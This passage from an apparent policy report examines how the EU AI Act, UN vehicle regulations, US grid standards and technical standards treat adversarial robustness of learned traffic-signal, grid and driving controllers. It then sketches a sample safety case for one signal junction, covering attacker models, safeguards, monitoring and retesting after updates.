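The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes AI systems intended as safety components in managing road traffic or supplying electricity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, referring to draft guidelines, classes a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly as high-risk, but not one that only analyses traffic flow without directly changing anything on the road.

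A learned signal controller at a busy junction would probably count as a safety component, although a supplier might argue that it only reduces delay because a separate monitor prevents conflicting greens. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the definition to exclude systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimization or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The Commission's examples treat gridlock and blocked ambulances as dangers.

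It is less clear whether grid controllers are high-risk. The Commission counts a program that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution or shutdown. It excludes one that detects anomalies for a human operator to check, though the same product could fit both descriptions. None of the grid examples is a control policy that sets voltages or switches lines itself, but such a policy would seem to meet the definition if its mistakes could cause a dangerous blackout.

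Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must include measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article doesn't specify which tests to use, what failure rate is acceptable or how strong an attack the system must withstand. Technical standards are supposed to supply more detail, and the Omnibus cites their delay as one reason for postponing the rules.

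The new dates depend on why a system is high-risk:

| System | Main requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed in Annex III, including safety components for road traffic and electricity | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a regulated product, or itself such a product, under Annex I | 2 August 2028, though separate laws govern vehicles |
| Already in service before the relevant date | Only after a significant design change |
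| Already in service and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). A city could therefore install a learned signal controller in 2027 and have until August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changed the design first. A private utility could run an unchanged controller indefinitely.

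Two features of the Act limit what an authority can learn from a declaration that a controller complies with it. The Omnibus indicates that independent assessment bodies currently handle only the biometric systems in Annex III. Suppliers of signal and grid controllers would normally assess their own products. A product that meets the EU's general cybersecurity law, the Cyber Resilience Act, can also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. An authority should therefore ask for the underlying tests and check whether they included falsified inputs to the policy.

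### Vehicles under type approval

Vehicles must instead pass type approval, in which an authority approves a design before the manufacturer sells it. Most of the AI Act, including Article 15, doesn't apply directly to products governed by type-approval laws, so the August 2028 date is not a deadline for self-driving cars to meet Article 15. Instead, the Act requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new approval rules, as Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII* shows for farm vehicles.

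The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs approval of fully automated vehicles for certain uses, such as travel within a predefined area. It combines performance requirements and tests with the manufacturer's evidence, which approval authorities or their technical services assess. The overall risk must not exceed that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The 2022 definitions of safety cover malfunctions, missed detections, bad weather and foreseeable misuse, but do not mention deliberate attacks.

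UN Regulation No. 155, which many countries apply, covers vehicle cybersecurity. A manufacturer must have a certified system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to each vehicle type and carry out "appropriate and sufficient" testing of its protections. Authorities have considerable freedom in how they assess these measures. According to guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, an authority shares information about its assessment at least 14 days before granting a first approval, and other authorities can comment.

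On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. One version, UN Regulation No. 185, allows countries to recognize one another's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries to write into national law, including countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

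The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both require a safety case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but that the rules set no fixed test procedures for showing this. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that depend more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria.

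The human benchmark could help an authority judge attacks. A careful driver would not brake because of a printed pattern on a wall, so the authority could fail a car that did. But the benchmark doesn't determine which patterns to test, or how to weigh the risk of a rare attack against a reduction in ordinary crashes. The manufacturer would have to propose answers that the authority accepts.

Guidance on applying the new rules was still in draft ahead of a September 2026 meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). A related proposal, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would require manufacturers to file a report whenever they identify a cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant computer in the car. It is unclear whether this would cover a roadside patch, which can mislead a car without anyone breaking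 into its computers. The UN working group plans further amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, so there is time to address this.

### American grid rules and official guidance

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops the mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States. Its Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover equipment whose loss or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. A policy that switched lines every five minutes would probably be covered, while one that only prepared future operating plans probably would not. Local distribution networks, such as the one in Chung and Zhang's tests, generally fall outside these standards.

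The CIP standards require utilities to control access, manage changes to software and check that security controls still work afterwards. These requirements make false readings harder to introduce. One standard protects real-time data passing between control centres, but it does not cover the links from field sensors to a control centre, and Dini and colleagues identified those links as a weak point. The standards do not require anyone to test how a policy responds if false readings get through.

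In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a task needs it, establish governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safes. The guidance is voluntary and sets no threshold for approving a controller.

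| Rule or guidance | Test | Threshold | Treatment of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | None named | "Appropriate" robustness | Duty to address adversarial inputs where appropriate |
| UN Regulation No. 155 | "Appropriate and sufficient" testing | No numerical limit | Duty to assess and manage cyber risks |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and its global counterpart | No fixed procedure | At least as safe as a competent, careful driver | Manufacturer's safety case |
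| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Driving tests and review of evidence | Risk no higher than comparable manual driving | Outside the 2022 definitions of safety |
| NERC CIP | Checks of security controls | None for responses to false readings | Duty to protect systems and some data links |
| CISA and partners | Advises testing | None | Voluntary advice |

### What technical standards add

Technical standards can specify what evidence an applicant should collect. Most of the relevant ones concern vehicles, but their methods could also help with traffic signals and power grids.

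ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in low sun. Developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such failures and try to reduce the number of dangerous situations they don't know about. It excludes cybersecurity threats. Under ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 for AI in road vehicles, developers set safety requirements for the AI component, use suitable training data, evaluate the component and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

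Under ISO/SAE 21434, developers identify what could be attacked, trace possible attack routes, and rate the harm and feasibility of each attack. Feasibility can depend on the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need. An applicant could use this analysis to justify the attack budget it assumes, for example by showing that falsifying the vehicle messages from one road takes a cheap transmitter, while falsifying every sensor requires access to a locked cabinet.

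UL 4600 describes what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. It lists hazards and topics to consider, and calls for independent assessment and measures of performance in service. It doesn't require a set number of test miles or define how safe the product must be.

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It classifies attackers by their goals, abilities and knowledge, and separates attacks during training from attacks during operation. Applicants and testers can use it as a common vocabulary and to check whether they have missed any attacks.

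None of these five documents fixes an attacker budget. This is partly sensible, because no single number could measure both a phantom queue and a false voltage. A universal limit would also encourage developers to train for that limit alone, and a controller that passed could still fail just above it. CARRL's collisions, for example, rose ninefold just above a budget of 0.05. But an applicant that chooses its own budget can choose one that its controller withstands. The authority should therefore agree the budget before testing begins, based on what an attacker could reach at the site.

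### A safety case for one signal controller

Suppose a city wants to run a single junction with a learned controller like the one in Cologne, using queue data from vehicle messages. The table shows one way to divide the work.

| Part of the case | What the authority needs to see | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The longest acceptable waits, and the traffic conditions covered | City, with the authority's agreement |
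| Attacker model | Who can alter which readings, by how much and for how long | City and an independent security team |
| Adaptive test | The worst results against the exact weights, with all safeguards switched on | Testers whom the supplier doesn't control |
| Safeguards | Evidence that each one works when the vehicle messages are false | Signal engineers |
| Monitoring | Measurements from a source the attacker can't alter through vehicle messages | City |
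| Withdrawal | Conditions for switching the policy off, and a tested replacement | Authority and city |

The city could make three testable claims in place of "the controller is secure", which is too vague to test: conflicting greens never appear; every lane gets a green within about two minutes, whatever vehicles report; and if someone fakes up to 20 vehicles in each lane of one road, the average wait on every other road stays below 40 seconds. The 40-second limit is only an example, and the authority would have to compare it with waits under the present signals.

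The conflict monitor supports the first claim, because it reads the lamp circuits and not the traffic data. A simple rule can support the second. Suppose four of the eight phases together serve every lane, and a separate program gives priority to any of the four that has been without a green for 80 seconds, taking the longest-waiting first. Up to 10 seconds may pass before the next decision, and three other phases may be ahead, each taking 10 seconds. The wait before the phase's turn is therefore at most

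80 + 10 + 3 × 10 = 120 seconds,

plus three seconds of yellow. The program needs only a clock and the state of the lights, so the proof holds for any false queue and any policy weights.

Under the rule, the policy would still control the signals at least half the time, since serving all four phases takes 40 seconds in every 80 or more. But the rule guarantees only a seven-second green, which lets perhaps three cars through from each lane, so a long queue could keep growing even when the rule works as intended.

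The third claim therefore depends on testing. The testers should include the simple attack of always reporting the maximum, which did the most harm among the single-road attacks in Cologne, as well as adversaries trained against the complete system. Ordinary traffic varies at random even when the attack is fixed, so the testers can apply the 3/p rule to each attack. If 300 independent simulated rush hours contain no breach of the limit, they can claim with 95% confidence that this attack, though not necessarily a better one, would cause a breach in fewer than 1% of rush hours like those simulated.

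The attacker model may be the hardest part to justify. In Cologne, an attacker who could alter all 16 inputs caused longer waits than under the fixed-time plan. The city could exclude this attacker only by showing that nobody can easily reach the device that combines the four roads' reports. Excluding the attacker may be unjustified if that device is on the same network as the radio receivers. Even if the city excludes this stronger attacker, the testers should report the result so that the authority can see what depends on the network's security.

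Monitoring needs a separate source of data. The Nashville policy looked better on its own radar data than on independent camera data. At the junction, the city could use loops or cameras to measure the wait on each road and compare actual queues with reported ones. It should also record how often the priority rule overrides the policy, since a sudden rise could mean an attack or a change in traffic.

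The conditions for withdrawal should be specific enough for staff to act on at night without calling a meeting. The city might switch to another control method if measured waits exceed the limit for 15 minutes, or if reported queues exceed loop counts by a set amount. It might suspend the policy altogether if a safeguard fails or someone demonstrates an attack that disproves a claim in the case for approval. The replacement has to perform better than the controller under attack, which the Cologne fixed-time plan would not have done during the single-road attacks.

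### Changes after approval

Approval should cover one identified set of weights and the surrounding software and settings. The supplier may propose a change, but the authority should decide whether it needs a new test, and the controller should accept only versions the authority has approved. Automatic retraining at the junction would change the weights without approval and expose the policy to poisoning.

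Vehicle regulators take a similar approach. A paper summarized by GlobalAutoRegs explains that regulated safety systems do not learn in the field. Retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer must validate and verify again before sending it to vehicles under UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates. Separate UN guidance recommends that AI software updates not significantly change certified functions unless certification resumes.

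The AI Act is more flexible. A supplier can describe future changes in its original assessment, and a system that keeps learning within those limits does not need to be assessed again. This may suit a controller whose settings adjust within a narrow range, but it is hard to predict what a change to a neural network's weights will do. For example, one of Zhang and colleagues' robot policies became less robust late in its training.

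Applicants don't have to remake the whole case after retraining a policy. At the junction, the claims about conflicting greens and maximum waits still hold because they don't depend on the weights. The claim about average waits does, so it has to be retested with new adversaries trained against the new policy. Applicants who rely more on independent safeguards will therefore have less to retest after each update. This matters because Qu and colleagues recommend frequent updates to make trained attacks obsolete, and each update would otherwise require a full set of tests.

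If someone discovers an attack, the supplier may want to install a new policy within hours, before anyone has tested it properly. The city would be safer switching to the approved replacement, or to an earlier policy that withstands the attack, until the tests are complete.

The case for approval can also go out of date while the policy stays the same. In the I-SIG tests, planning five stages ahead gave good protection when every car had a transmitter, but not when only some did. A city that approved a controller under one level of transmitter use would need to test it again as that level changed. New sensors, a redesigned junction or an easier way to forge vehicle messages would be equally good reasons to retest. The authority should set a review date even if none of these changes seems to have happened.
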